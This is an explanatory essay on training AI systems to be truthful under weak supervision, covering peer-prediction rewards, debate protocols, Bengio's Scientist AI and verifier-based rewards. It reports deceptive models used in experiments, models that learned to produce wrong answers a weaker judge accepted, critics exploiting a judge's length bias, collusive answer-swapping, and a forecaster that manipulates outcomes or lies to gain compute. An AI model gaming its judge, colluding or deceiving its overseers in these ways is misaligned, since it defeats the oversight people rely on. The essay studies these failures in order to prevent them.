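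In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a rule that removes this pressure to conform, the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. Her answer then earns

log (actual share who gave it / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. The score is positive when an answer is more common than people predicted. A second score rewards accurate predictions, so nobody gains by distorting them.

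In slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), Qiu, Carroll and Allen use a problem from the 1982 SAT, an American university entrance test, to show how a minority can win. A circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it rotate before returning to its starting point? The correct answer is 4, because going round the curve adds a turn to the obvious answer of 3, the ratio of the radii. The person who set the problem got it wrong. Suppose that 70 people out of 100 answer 3 and expect 95% of people to agree. The other 30 answer 4 but see why the mistake is tempting, so they expect 80% to answer 3. The average predicted share for 4 is then about 8%, while the actual share is 30%. Using base-2 logarithms, answering 4 scores about 2.0 bits and answering 3 scores about −0.4 bits.

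However, the rule is designed only to reward honesty. A respondent who reasons by probability theory treats her own opinion as evidence that other people share it, so she expects it to be more common than others predict. People who believe the answer is 3 therefore also expect to earn the most by saying so. A minority who believed a conspiracy theory and knew that most people rejected it could earn the same bonus as the people who answered 4.

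Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used Prelec's score as a training reward to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to adapt an answer to what the user seems to believe. They sampled several responses to each question from one model and treated these as the respondents. On true/false questions, the rate at which the model changed its answer under pressure from a user fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The reward didn't use an answer key, but Mytsyk and colleagues note that their method tracks the model's own belief, so the gain in accuracy depends on what the model already knew.

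Mytsyk and colleagues also compared four peer-prediction rules. Honest reporting is an equilibrium under all four, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to report dishonestly. Only the two rules that give larger rewards for rarer answers reduced sycophancy. They conjecture that these larger rewards caused the reduction. If so, the theorems about honesty may not explain why the training worked.

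### Scoring one model by what it reveals about another

Qiu and colleagues adapted a different rule, which does not ask the informants for predictions. Schoenebeck and Yu (2023) had introduced it in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*. One participant is the source, whose answer earns the reward. Another is the target, whose answer is the thing to predict. A third model, the expert, states how probable the target's answer is before and after it sees the source's answer. The source earns

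log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer),

which is positive if its answer made the expert's prediction better. Every participant serves as source and as target with every other, and no participant knows which role it has. The expert, whose own reward comes from a proper scoring rule, never has to judge whether an answer is right, only what one answer suggests about another. This resembles the mutual predictability that ICM uses to choose labels, but here the predicted answers come from different models.

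Take a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely, and two informants who are each right 80% of the time, independently. They are both right with probability 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. Before hearing the source, the expert gives each possible answer from the target a probability of 0.5. Afterwards it gives 0.68 to the answer that matches the source's. Agreement therefore earns log₂(0.68/0.5) = 0.444 bits and disagreement earns log₂(0.32/0.5) = −0.644 bits. An honest source can expect

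0.68 × 0.444 − 0.32 × 0.644 = 0.096 bits.

A source that gives an empty answer, such as "it is hard to say", leaves the expert's prediction at 0.5 and scores zero. If only one source lies, saying yes when it believes no, it agrees with the target 32% of the time, and its expected score is 0.32 × 0.444 − 0.68 × 0.644 = −0.30 bits.

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem generalises this result. It assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning that they start with the same probabilities for every combination of private answers the participants might hold. Everyone answering honestly is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. The proof relies on an honest source's expected score being equal to the mutual information between its answer and the target's, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. Replacing an honest answer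 with something computed from it can't increase the mutual information.

Real models have different training data, so they won't share a prior exactly. The second theorem allows their priors to differ, provided that those of participants and experts are independent draws from the same population. It needs n participants and m experts, with

m, n ≥ [16(I₀ + L₀)/ε] × log[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ].

Here |A| is the number of possible answers, I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can bear on another's, and L₀ limits how far two priors can disagree about an answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, no participant can then gain more than ε by being the only one to answer dishonestly.

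The formula can require very large pools. Suppose a question has four options and everyone gives each option a probability of at least 1%. In the worst case, keeping ε at 0.1 with 95% confidence then takes about 7,500 participants and as many experts. Even that ε is larger than the 0.07 that honest informants earn in the example, measured in the same units (natural logarithms). Smaller pools may still work, because the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but the theorem does not cover the small groups of models used in the experiments.

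### Shared lies and shared errors

If both informants swap yes and no, and the expert expects it, the expert can translate each answer back. The swap destroys no information, so they again earn 0.096 bits. This is a limit of the rule itself. Schoenebeck and Yu prove that honesty earns strictly more than any other equilibrium except those that merely permute the answers, which earn the same.

The starting point of training might break this tie, because ordinary language models mostly say yes when they mean yes. If one model were the first to reverse its answers, its expected score would fall from 0.096 to −0.30. Participants known to be honest would help too, since the others would have to agree with them. Some questions with known answers would also help, because reversed informants would get only 20% of them right, but this assumes that the models behave the same way on questions that nobody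 can check. An expert who insisted on the ordinary meanings of the words would not break the tie, because informants who both reverse their answers still agree 68% of the time.

The expert also has to notice when the informants change their behaviour. If both informants always say yes and the expert still believes they are honest, they agree every time and earn 0.444 bits, more than four times the honest score. Once the expert realises the answers carry no information, the score drops to zero. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) describe uninformative equilibria as a long-standing concern in peer prediction.

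| What the informants do | What the expert expects | Source's expected score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | Honest answers | 0.096 |
| The source gives an empty answer | An empty answer | 0 |
| Only the source lies | Honest answers | −0.30 |
| Both swap yes and no | Swapped answers | 0.096 |
| Both always say yes | Honest answers | 0.444 |

Honest informants can also share an error. Suppose that both believe whatever the same almanac says, and that the almanac is no better than a coin toss. They agree every time, and if the expert knows that they do, each scores a full bit, ten times what the independent informants score for being right 80% of the time. The score measures how much the answers have in common, whether or not they are correct.

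The opposite case is a discovery that only one participant has made. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues point out that if Alice knows something that has no bearing on what anyone else will say, she has no reason under the rule to report it. They propose large and varied pools of participants, perhaps including people, so that she can never be sure she is the only one who knows. They suggest the same remedy for collusion but admit that in both cases it is more a heuristic than a robust solution.

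### Peer prediction with language models

To test the rule in training, Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, law and medicine. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and the researchers told one of them to give false but convincing answers. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about sixty times smaller. The researchers lowered a model's accuracy by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on grades from a judge model, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

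The experiment shows that the reward can restore truthfulness, but not that it can teach a model anything new. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model. The researchers also computed the scores once, before this training, so the model could not learn to exploit the expert.

In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues measured how well the scores distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. A judge model that graded answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold, and it generally worked better as the gap widened. They argue that a capable expert can predict the target's answer with little help from the source, while a weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest source helps it a lot and a deceptive one hurts it a lot.

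The same trend makes peer prediction a poor choice when a capable judge is available. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, but −0.16 with one of 7 billion, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger expert. Direct grading by a 7-billion-parameter judge reached a correlation of 0.24. A smaller expert was not always better, though. When Qwen2.5-3B was the expert for honest and deceptive versions of the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the honest version scored higher on only 44% of the questions.

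The scores also depend on how many participants are deceptive. Suppose that the expert in the yes-or-no example treats every answer as honest. An informant then gains 0.096 bits on average from each other informant on her side and loses 0.30 to each one on the other. With one liar among four, the honest informants average −0.03 and the liar −0.30. With three liars, the liars average −0.03 and the honest informant −0.30. Similarly, Qiu and colleagues found that when a 7-billion-parameter model was the expert, deceptive participants outscored honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher overall even when three of the four were deceptive. The advantage of weak experts also persisted when the participants came from different model families and half of them were deceptive, so similarity to an honest majority cannot fully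 explain it.

Results also differed by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical topics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' priors differ less in scientific and technical fields. These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to use the method on philosophy or other contested subjects.

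### Debate before a weaker judge

Peer prediction gives no participant the chance to point out another's mistake. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems should argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, who rewards the more convincing one. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining it, because a liar has to defend every part of a false story while an opponent needs to expose only one. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater wins, the other loses. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that the debaters would otherwise have reasons to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy.

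*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a large change to a computer program. One system, the writer, makes the change, and another, the critic, looks for faults. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value. The writer traces the function step by step to show that it doesn't, and the critic challenges a step that relies on a library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that it is for a different version from the one in use. A person can then check the version number and settle the dispute without understanding the rest of the program.

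Narrowing a dispute in this way saves a lot of work. If the debaters halve a million-step argument at each turn and pursue only the disputed half, they reach a single step after about 20 turns. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises Irving and colleagues' proof that, with optimal play, a judge who works in polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE. Polynomial time means that the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that it contains problems far too hard for such a judge to solve alone.

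The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is right about the final small claim. Debate therefore still needs a source of truth, but only for claims simple enough for the judge to get right. If the debaters and the judge all accept a false premise, nobody will challenge it.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The assumption of unlimited computing power hides a serious weakness, the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A liar can break a false claim into parts so that everyone knows one part is false but nobody can tell which.

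Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and asserts that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater has to choose a range to dispute. She knows that the claim is false, but finding the faulty range means factoring x. If she guesses wrong, the dishonest debater wins. Arguments whose errors were similarly hard to locate also arose in earlier experiments with debate.

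Brown-Cohen and colleagues replied with a protocol in which the opponent does not have to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, claims an answer. Bob, the estimator, states how likely it is to be right.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for these.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the original claim was too high, too low or about right. She gains if his probabilities for the subclaims imply an error in the direction she named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
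4. She chooses a subclaim, and they repeat the process on it. At the last level, a human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities.

In the example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains the smaller factor and give each a 90% chance of being empty. Suppose Alice picks a range and says 90% is too low. If she has no idea where the factor is, she is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1 each time, but she loses 0.9 the tenth time, so her average gain is zero. Bob wins without locating the flaw because Alice can't locate it either.

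The main theorem establishes soundness and completeness. Soundness means that for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who does well against her on average with not much more computing power than she has. Completeness means that an honest Alice can win against any Bob, but only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's probability by at most ε changes the conclusion's probability by at most ρε. A claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do, has ρ = 4. A 100-step proof that fails if any step does can have ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could add up to certain failure. If the only arguments for a true claim are unstable, the protocol rejects the claim.

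The guarantee also weakens as arguments grow more complex. An honest Alice is guaranteed an expected payoff of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the depth of the argument, so with ρ = 4 and d = 3 it is 1/256. Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per level, and this factor is about a billion when q is 10. A revision of the paper corrected an error in its main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

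### How debate has worked in practice

The first clear successes came when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) explains that a judge who hears only one adviser can't tell whether contrary evidence doesn't exist or the adviser is hiding it. An opponent can produce the hidden evidence. The results are more mixed when the judge has all the evidence but is less capable than the debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates on logic puzzles in which a model judge chose wrongly. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, often even though the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument.

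Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated when debate helps a judge. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge gave better verdicts after a debate than after hearing only the proposer. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without testing them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

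They also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had reported a similar result: judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading speeches from two sides that never saw each other's arguments. In these experiments, most of the benefit came from having a second opinion. This only weakly supports the original premise, which depends on each side answering the other.

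People may make better judges than weak models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most people and had about half of the judges start with a false belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a conversation with a single adviser made no significant difference. The gain is real but modest, since guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on related questions rose by a smaller, statistically insignificant amount. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

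Carro and colleagues also had groups of judges deliberate. In groups of copies of one model, correct judges in the minority gave up their answers more often than mistaken judges in the minority corrected theirs, even when the correct minority was more confident. In groups of different models, the pattern reversed. This is some evidence for the variety that Qiu and colleagues recommend in peer prediction.

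All of these studies except the one on self-play used debaters that had not been trained to win. Training matters because it rewards a debater for exploiting any weakness it finds in the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to produce wrong ones that the judge accepted, so its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. When the same model also learned to act as a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held steady. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability may matter more than the higher peak because, as with ICM, a trainer without correct answers can't tell when to stop.

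This success depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques became much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards longer texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave the critic little room to explain a complicated error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge unless the trainer restricts them. They describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

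## The view that the data should be relabelled so the model infers what is true

Consistency searches, peer prediction and debate all start with models already trained to imitate human text. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, wants to change the training text. His proposal, Scientist AI, would relabel each text as a record that somebody wrote it. The model would then have to explain why people wrote what they did, and one possible explanation is that it was true.

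*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced the idea, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) developed it into a mathematical argument. Most of that argument is about safety, but part of it is about whether such a system would give accurate answers.

### What people said and what is so

Scientist AI works with statements that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Before training, an automated process that Bengio and colleagues call epistemic contextualization turns every source into such statements. It marks most of them as communication acts, which record that a named source said something, and where and when. It reserves a second form, factual syntax, for measurements, proofs, the output of computations, and hypotheses whose truth the model has to estimate.

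For example, the Flat Earth Society claims in its FAQ that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The training record would state that the Society claimed this in 2025. That record would be true even though the claim is false, and nobody would have to judge the claim to write it. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes a true statement once the record says who said it. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) called this a "truthification pipeline" and said that even claims in scientific papers should count as communication acts.

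Relabelling alone would produce a model that predicts who says what. To make the model infer what is true, Bengio and colleagues require that whenever it has to explain why someone asserted X, the possible explanations include "X is true", written in factual syntax. This statement is a latent variable, meaning that the model doesn't directly observe whether it is true and has to infer this from what it does observe. A component called the Explainer proposes other latent statements, for instance that the writer belongs to a group with a shared false belief. The predictor, not the Explainer, assigns the probabilities.

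If LatGPT had learned from relabelled church texts, a user could ask it either what a bishop would say about the Earth's motion or, in factual syntax, whether the Earth moves. Bengio argues that ordinary language models can answer only the first kind of question, because they learned to produce what a person would write.

### Working back from assertions to facts

The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement should have in light of all the data. Bengio and colleagues write it as

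Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where y is the statement in question, x is any context that the user supplies, Dₙ is the dataset of n records, and P₀ is the prior, the probabilities before any data. The prior covers a vast range of causal theories about how facts depend on one another, and it could give simpler theories more probability. The posterior averages over these theories. If a theory with probability 0.8 gives an event a 0.9 chance, and its only rival gives the event a 0.4 chance, the answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80.

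Suppose that X has a prior probability of 0.5 and that three independent sources assert it. Each would assert X with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. The probability that all three assert it is 0.9³ = 0.729 if X is true and 0.3³ = 0.027 if it is false, so the posterior probability of X is

0.729 / (0.729 + 0.027) = 0.96.

If the second and third sources merely copied the first, their assertions add nothing, and the posterior is only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

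It is usually unknown whether the sources copied one another, so copying becomes another latent variable. If copying and independence were equally likely beforehand, the probability of X given the three assertions is 0.83. The probability of copying rises from 0.50 to 0.61, because three matching assertions are more likely when two of them are copies.

If people are equally likely to assert a claim whether or not it is true, their assertions are not evidence for it. Suppose writers under the Church's authority would say 95% of the time that the Earth stands still, whether or not it does. A thousand of their books would then leave the probability that it stands still unchanged. Bengio made a similar point in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Many people saying that the Earth is flat need not persuade the model, because a shared false belief better explains their words, given everything else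 known about the planet.

Training can improve the model's probability for X even though nobody labels X as true or false. Suppose each source asserts X with probability 0.9 if X is true and 0.3 if X is false, and the model starts with a probability of 0.5 for X. The model should assign the first assertion a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. Two independent assertions raise the probability of X to 0.9, so the model should assign a third a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. A model that kept X at 0.5 would still assign the third assertion a probability of 0.60, and its loss on that assertion would be larger (0.51 instead of 0.17, using natural logarithms).

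But the loss would be just as low if the variable labelled "X is true" instead tracked whether most people believe X. Each person could also be 90% likely to assert X if most people believe it, and 30% likely if they don't. To separate truth from belief, the model needs evidence that depends on the facts in some other way.

### When nobody knows which sources are reliable

The example also treated the sources' reliability as known. Suppose instead that the sources all belong to one tradition of writers, which is equally likely to be truthful or systematically false. Its writers answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time if the tradition is truthful, and 10% of the time if it is systematically false. The probability that a writer asserts X is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 if X is true, and also 0.5 if X is false, so the assertion is no evidence either way.

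More assertions don't help, because the model can learn from them which answers go together but not which set of answers is true. Liu and Chen's correction and Burns and colleagues' probe have the same limitation.

Verified facts can resolve it. Suppose the tradition also asserted Z, and a measurement shows that Z is true. The probability that the tradition is truthful rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability of X becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A second confirmed claim raises the probability of X to 0.89. The model can therefore use a measurement on one question to help answer another that nobody has measured.

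Other ways to break the tie are weaker. A prior on which most traditions are truthful would break it, but if that prior gives this tradition a 60% chance of being truthful, agreement among its writers cannot raise the probability of X above 60%. Logic can expose a tradition that reverses every answer, because it would sometimes call "A and B" true while calling A false. Burns and colleagues proposed this kind of check for their probe. However, people with false beliefs seldom reverse every answer. They are more likely to have an internally consistent account, as flat-Earth believers do.

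Because verified facts have so much influence, mistakes about them are damaging. Suppose the writers truthfully asserted Z, but the relabelling wrongly recorded "Z is false" as a measured fact. The probability that the tradition is truthful would fall to 0.1, and the probability of X to 0.18. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare, and recommend checks on data quality and greater uncertainty where errors could be dangerous.

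Someone still has to decide what counts as verified. Bengio and colleagues' definition allows only direct measurements, executed computations and proven statements, but their example of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun, which astronomers inferred from measurements. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that an early version could treat as verified only what 99.9% of people would agree with, and Bengio replied that the plan was to build a rough version along those lines. A trainer using that test in 1543 might well have marked as verified the claim that the Earth stands still. With relabelling, the trainer has to be right about far fewer claims, but she still has to be right about the ones she marks as facts.

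### The argument for accuracy

Bengio and colleagues' argument for accuracy has four parts, the first of which is that relabelling makes the learning problem well defined. Ordinary text contains contradictory claims, so it can't all be true. After relabelling, two people who contradict each other produce two true records, and a single account of the world can explain both.

The next step in the argument is that explaining these records favors facts over imitation. People's beliefs usually depend on how the world is. If a chemical compound has a certain property, that one fact can explain what many people write about it, in different languages and decades. A model without the fact has to account for each text separately. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that facts tend to give the more economical explanation, but it is disputed whether true explanations compress text better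 than false ones.

Training minimises an objective, J, which Bengio and colleagues require to be zero only when the predictor matches the posterior on every question. They claim that the predictor will approach the posterior with enough computation. Most interesting questions don't have a certain answer, even given all the data, but the posterior probability is a definite number. So "the posterior probability of X is between 0.7 and 0.8" is either true or false, even when X concerns something unobservable, such as a person's intentions. If the predictor's error is never more than 0.02, an answer between 0.72 and 0.78 guarantees that the posterior is between 0.7 and 0.8.

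The last part is that unjustified confidence becomes rare. With a tolerance of 0.1, Bengio and colleagues count a failure whenever the predictor gives a statement more than 95% but the posterior gives it less than 90%, or the predictor gives it less than 5% but the posterior gives it more than 10%. Each failure therefore requires the two to differ by more than 5 percentage points. If training makes differences that large rare, these failures must become rare too.

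The proof is simple because Bengio and colleagues assume that training brings the predictor close to the posterior on the questions people will ask, which would be the hard part for a real system. The result also concerns how often such failures occur, so the predictor could still be overconfident about a particular question. In his talk, Bengio said he expects that, in the limit of enough data and computation, people could trust the system's confident answers, though it might answer "unknown" to something it could have worked out.

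### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A forecaster that values its own accuracy can have a reason to influence the events it forecasts. Its expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is the event's probability and q is the forecast. The first term does not depend on q, but a forecaster whose forecasts affect what people do can reduce it by changing p. The term is largest when p is 0.5 and shrinks to zero as the event becomes certain to happen or certain not to.

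Suppose a bank has a 50% chance of failing if the forecaster publishes 50%, but publishing 95% would frighten depositors into withdrawing their money and raise the chance to 95%. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the expected penalty is 0.25 for the first and 0.0475 for the second, so a forecaster rewarded for future accuracy would do better by causing the panic. Bengio gave more extreme examples in the 80,000 Hours interview. A system whose goal was to make good predictions forever might lie to people to get more computing power, or kill everyone because a world without people would be easier to predict.

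Bengio and colleagues therefore want a "disinterested" predictor, one whose answers aren't influenced by the effects they would have. They require training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that the trainers must never reward or select a predictor because of the effects of releasing its answers. The predictor learns only to explain a fixed set of past records. The trainers can't choose among saved versions by checking which predicted best after release.

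The same rule excludes rewarding answers that raters like, since a rater's approval is an effect of the answer. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the system, argues that training models to please makes them "care" about the consequences of what they write and leads to sycophancy. The rule is meant to prevent cases like LatGPT giving a false answer to avoid angering a clergyman.

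The predictor can still answer questions about its own influence. It treats the release of a forecast as an intervention, an outside change to the world, and estimates what would follow. A forecast q is consistent if the predictor would still give q after taking the effect of publishing it into account:

q = Q(bank fails | do(publish q)),

where Q is the predictor's probability and "do" marks the intervention. In the bank example, both 0.50 and 0.95 satisfy this equation. The predictor doesn't choose between them. Separate software does, using explicit criteria that people can inspect, and the same software withholds answers that the predictor considers too likely to cause harm.

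These rules remove a reason to mislead people, but they don't supply any knowledge. They also prevent the predictor from learning from failed forecasts within the same training run. If people later observe the outcome, they can add it to a larger dataset for the next run. In the meantime, Bengio suggests having the model practise on past events, using only information from before they happened.

### Informal subjects and contested claims

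Most verified facts will come from mathematics, computing and the natural sciences. In history or politics, nearly every record is a communication act, so a model might never learn to use factual syntax properly in those subjects. Bengio and colleagues reply that their rule forces the model to estimate whether X is true in every subject where someone asserts X. They also expect the meaning of a factual statement to be anchored by its connections to other statements, since it has to fit with its paraphrases and translations, with statements that contradict it, and with any relevant measurements.

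This reply explains how the model gets practice with factual syntax, but evidence about reliability may not carry over between subjects. Suppose measurements have proved a tradition truthful about astronomy, and such a tradition has a 70% chance of being truthful about history and a 30% chance of being systematically false about it. If one of its writers asserts a historical claim that was otherwise an even bet, the claim's probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Further astronomical measurements can't raise this probability. An accurate predictor would report 66%, which is the right response to weak evidence but doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

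When an audience member at his talk asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said the meaning of latent variables might drift. He thought this unlikely, but proposed tests to compare what the variables mean with an ordinary language model's interpretation of them. Such tests could detect a variable whose meaning had become quite unrelated, but they might miss a drift from "true" to "widely believed", because the ordinary model was also trained on what people write.

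Other claims may have no truth value. Philosophers disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true or false, and the relabelling seems to require an answer. Bengio and colleagues reply that "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'" is true or false either way, so the model can learn from that statement even if the dispute is unresolved. They do not guarantee that the model will converge on moral truth, and they limit their claims about accuracy to statements with a definite truth value.

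The reply works for the record, but the model also has to explain the record. If "torture is wrong" is a claim about the world, the rule requires the model to consider whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues would turn "Red is the best color" into a statement about the speaker, because it only expresses a preference. Treating the moral claim the same way would assume that it also only expresses an attitude, and philosophers disagree about that.

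A simpler proposal, which avoids this difficulty, is to train a model by ordinary supervised learning to answer questions, including some that later events settle, and then ask it which action people will judge best in hindsight. There can be a definite fact about what people will judge best even if there is no fact about what is best. However, this makes human judgment the standard, so if an action misled people into approving of it afterwards, a model that predicted their approval would be correct.

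### Mistaken posteriors and hidden knowledge

A predictor that matches the posterior perfectly can still be wrong. Suppose X is true, but the prior gives it a probability of only 1%. The three independent assertions from the earlier example would raise that only to 21%. Bengio and colleagues would still call the predictor honest, because by honesty they mean calibrated answers with no strategy behind them. Assertions from two more independent sources would raise the probability to 71%, while copies of the existing assertions would not change it.

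Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior can be wrong because of a bad prior, too little data or a set of theories that leaves out the right one. Their argument requires that at least one available theory is correct, that the data become informative enough as they accumulate, and that nobody has selected the data to mislead. Exact Bayesian calculation is also infeasible for a problem of this size. For a real system, they recommend wide margins and declining to answer when uncertainty is large. They leave measuring the approximation error to future work.

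A model may also have learned something that its answers don't reveal, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In Scientist AI, the latent variables are ordinary sentences, so a user can ask about them directly. The Explainer's sentences also affect the final prediction, and the training objective penalises an explanation whose stated probabilities don't support its conclusion. Bengio and colleagues think this makes it harder for the model to give a plausible explanation unrelated to its answer.

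But the network could still contain information that it can't express in sentences. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have addressed only part of this problem, and there is also an impossibility theorem about it. Bengio considers the partial solution good enough for safety, since people can treat "unknown" as a reason for caution. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants answers to open questions, because a system that didn't report its discoveries would meet the same standard.

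### What still has to be shown

Bengio and colleagues describe two of their premises as empirical. One is that the theories that best explain the data will give facts a central role, rather than explaining what people say only by what other people say. The other is that the model will understand factual questions as people intend them, including in subjects where it has seen few verified facts. They support both premises with informal arguments and say developers should test these premises in any actual system.

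The relabelling process is also unfinished. The July 2026 paper lists the requirements the process must meet but gives no complete algorithm and reports no experiments. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement released with the paper, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and mentions experiments the team proposes to run.

Some of the proposed tests require the tester to know few correct answers. She could ask the model both whether a claim is true and whether someone would say it, and check that the answers differ where they should. She could also translate or paraphrase a factual question and see whether the probability stays the same, or ask about both a statement and its denial. As with the other consistency checks, passing would not prove that the factual answers are true. To test that, she would need questions on which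 common belief is wrong and the facts are known, preferably in subjects where the model had seen hardly any verified facts.

The theoretical guarantees apply only to a predictor trained from scratch on relabelled data, since a model that has already learned to imitate people may keep doing so. Training a model as large as the leading ones from scratch is expensive, so in the 80,000 Hours interview Bengio proposed training models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and separately fine-tuning existing large ones. The guarantees would not apply to the fine-tuned models, but testing them could show whether relabelling makes answers more honest without making the model less capable.

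## The view that accuracy has to be trained through verifiers

Bengio and colleagues would use verified facts to help a model work out which sources to trust. A more direct approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), is to reward the model whenever a verifier accepts its answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as central to recent improvements in reasoning.

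On this view, training doesn't need a reliable source of truth, because many answers are easier to check than to find. Finding a formula for an integral may take ingenuity, but a computer can test a proposed formula by evaluating it at a few points. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that a proof checker can confirm in seconds. A trainer can therefore reward correct answers that she couldn't have produced.

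He, Zuo and colleagues add that such a verifier doesn't get worse as the model gets better. A compiler, for example, applies the same rules to a simple program and a sophisticated one. A reward based on the model's own opinions changes whenever the model does, and it reflects only what the model already knows.

Many questions have no verifier. Supporters of this view can try to build verifiers for more subjects and hope that habits such as checking one's work will carry over to questions that still lack them.

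### What each verifier certifies

Verifiers differ in what they establish when they accept an answer.

| Verifier | What acceptance establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof follows from the stated axioms and definitions | Whether the formal theorem expresses what people meant |
| Test suite | The program passed these tests | How it behaves in other cases |
| Recorded outcome | The event happened or did not | Anything that has not happened yet or is not an event |
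| Retrieval | The answer agrees with a source | Whether the source is right |
| Judge model | The judge approves of the answer | Whether the judge is right |

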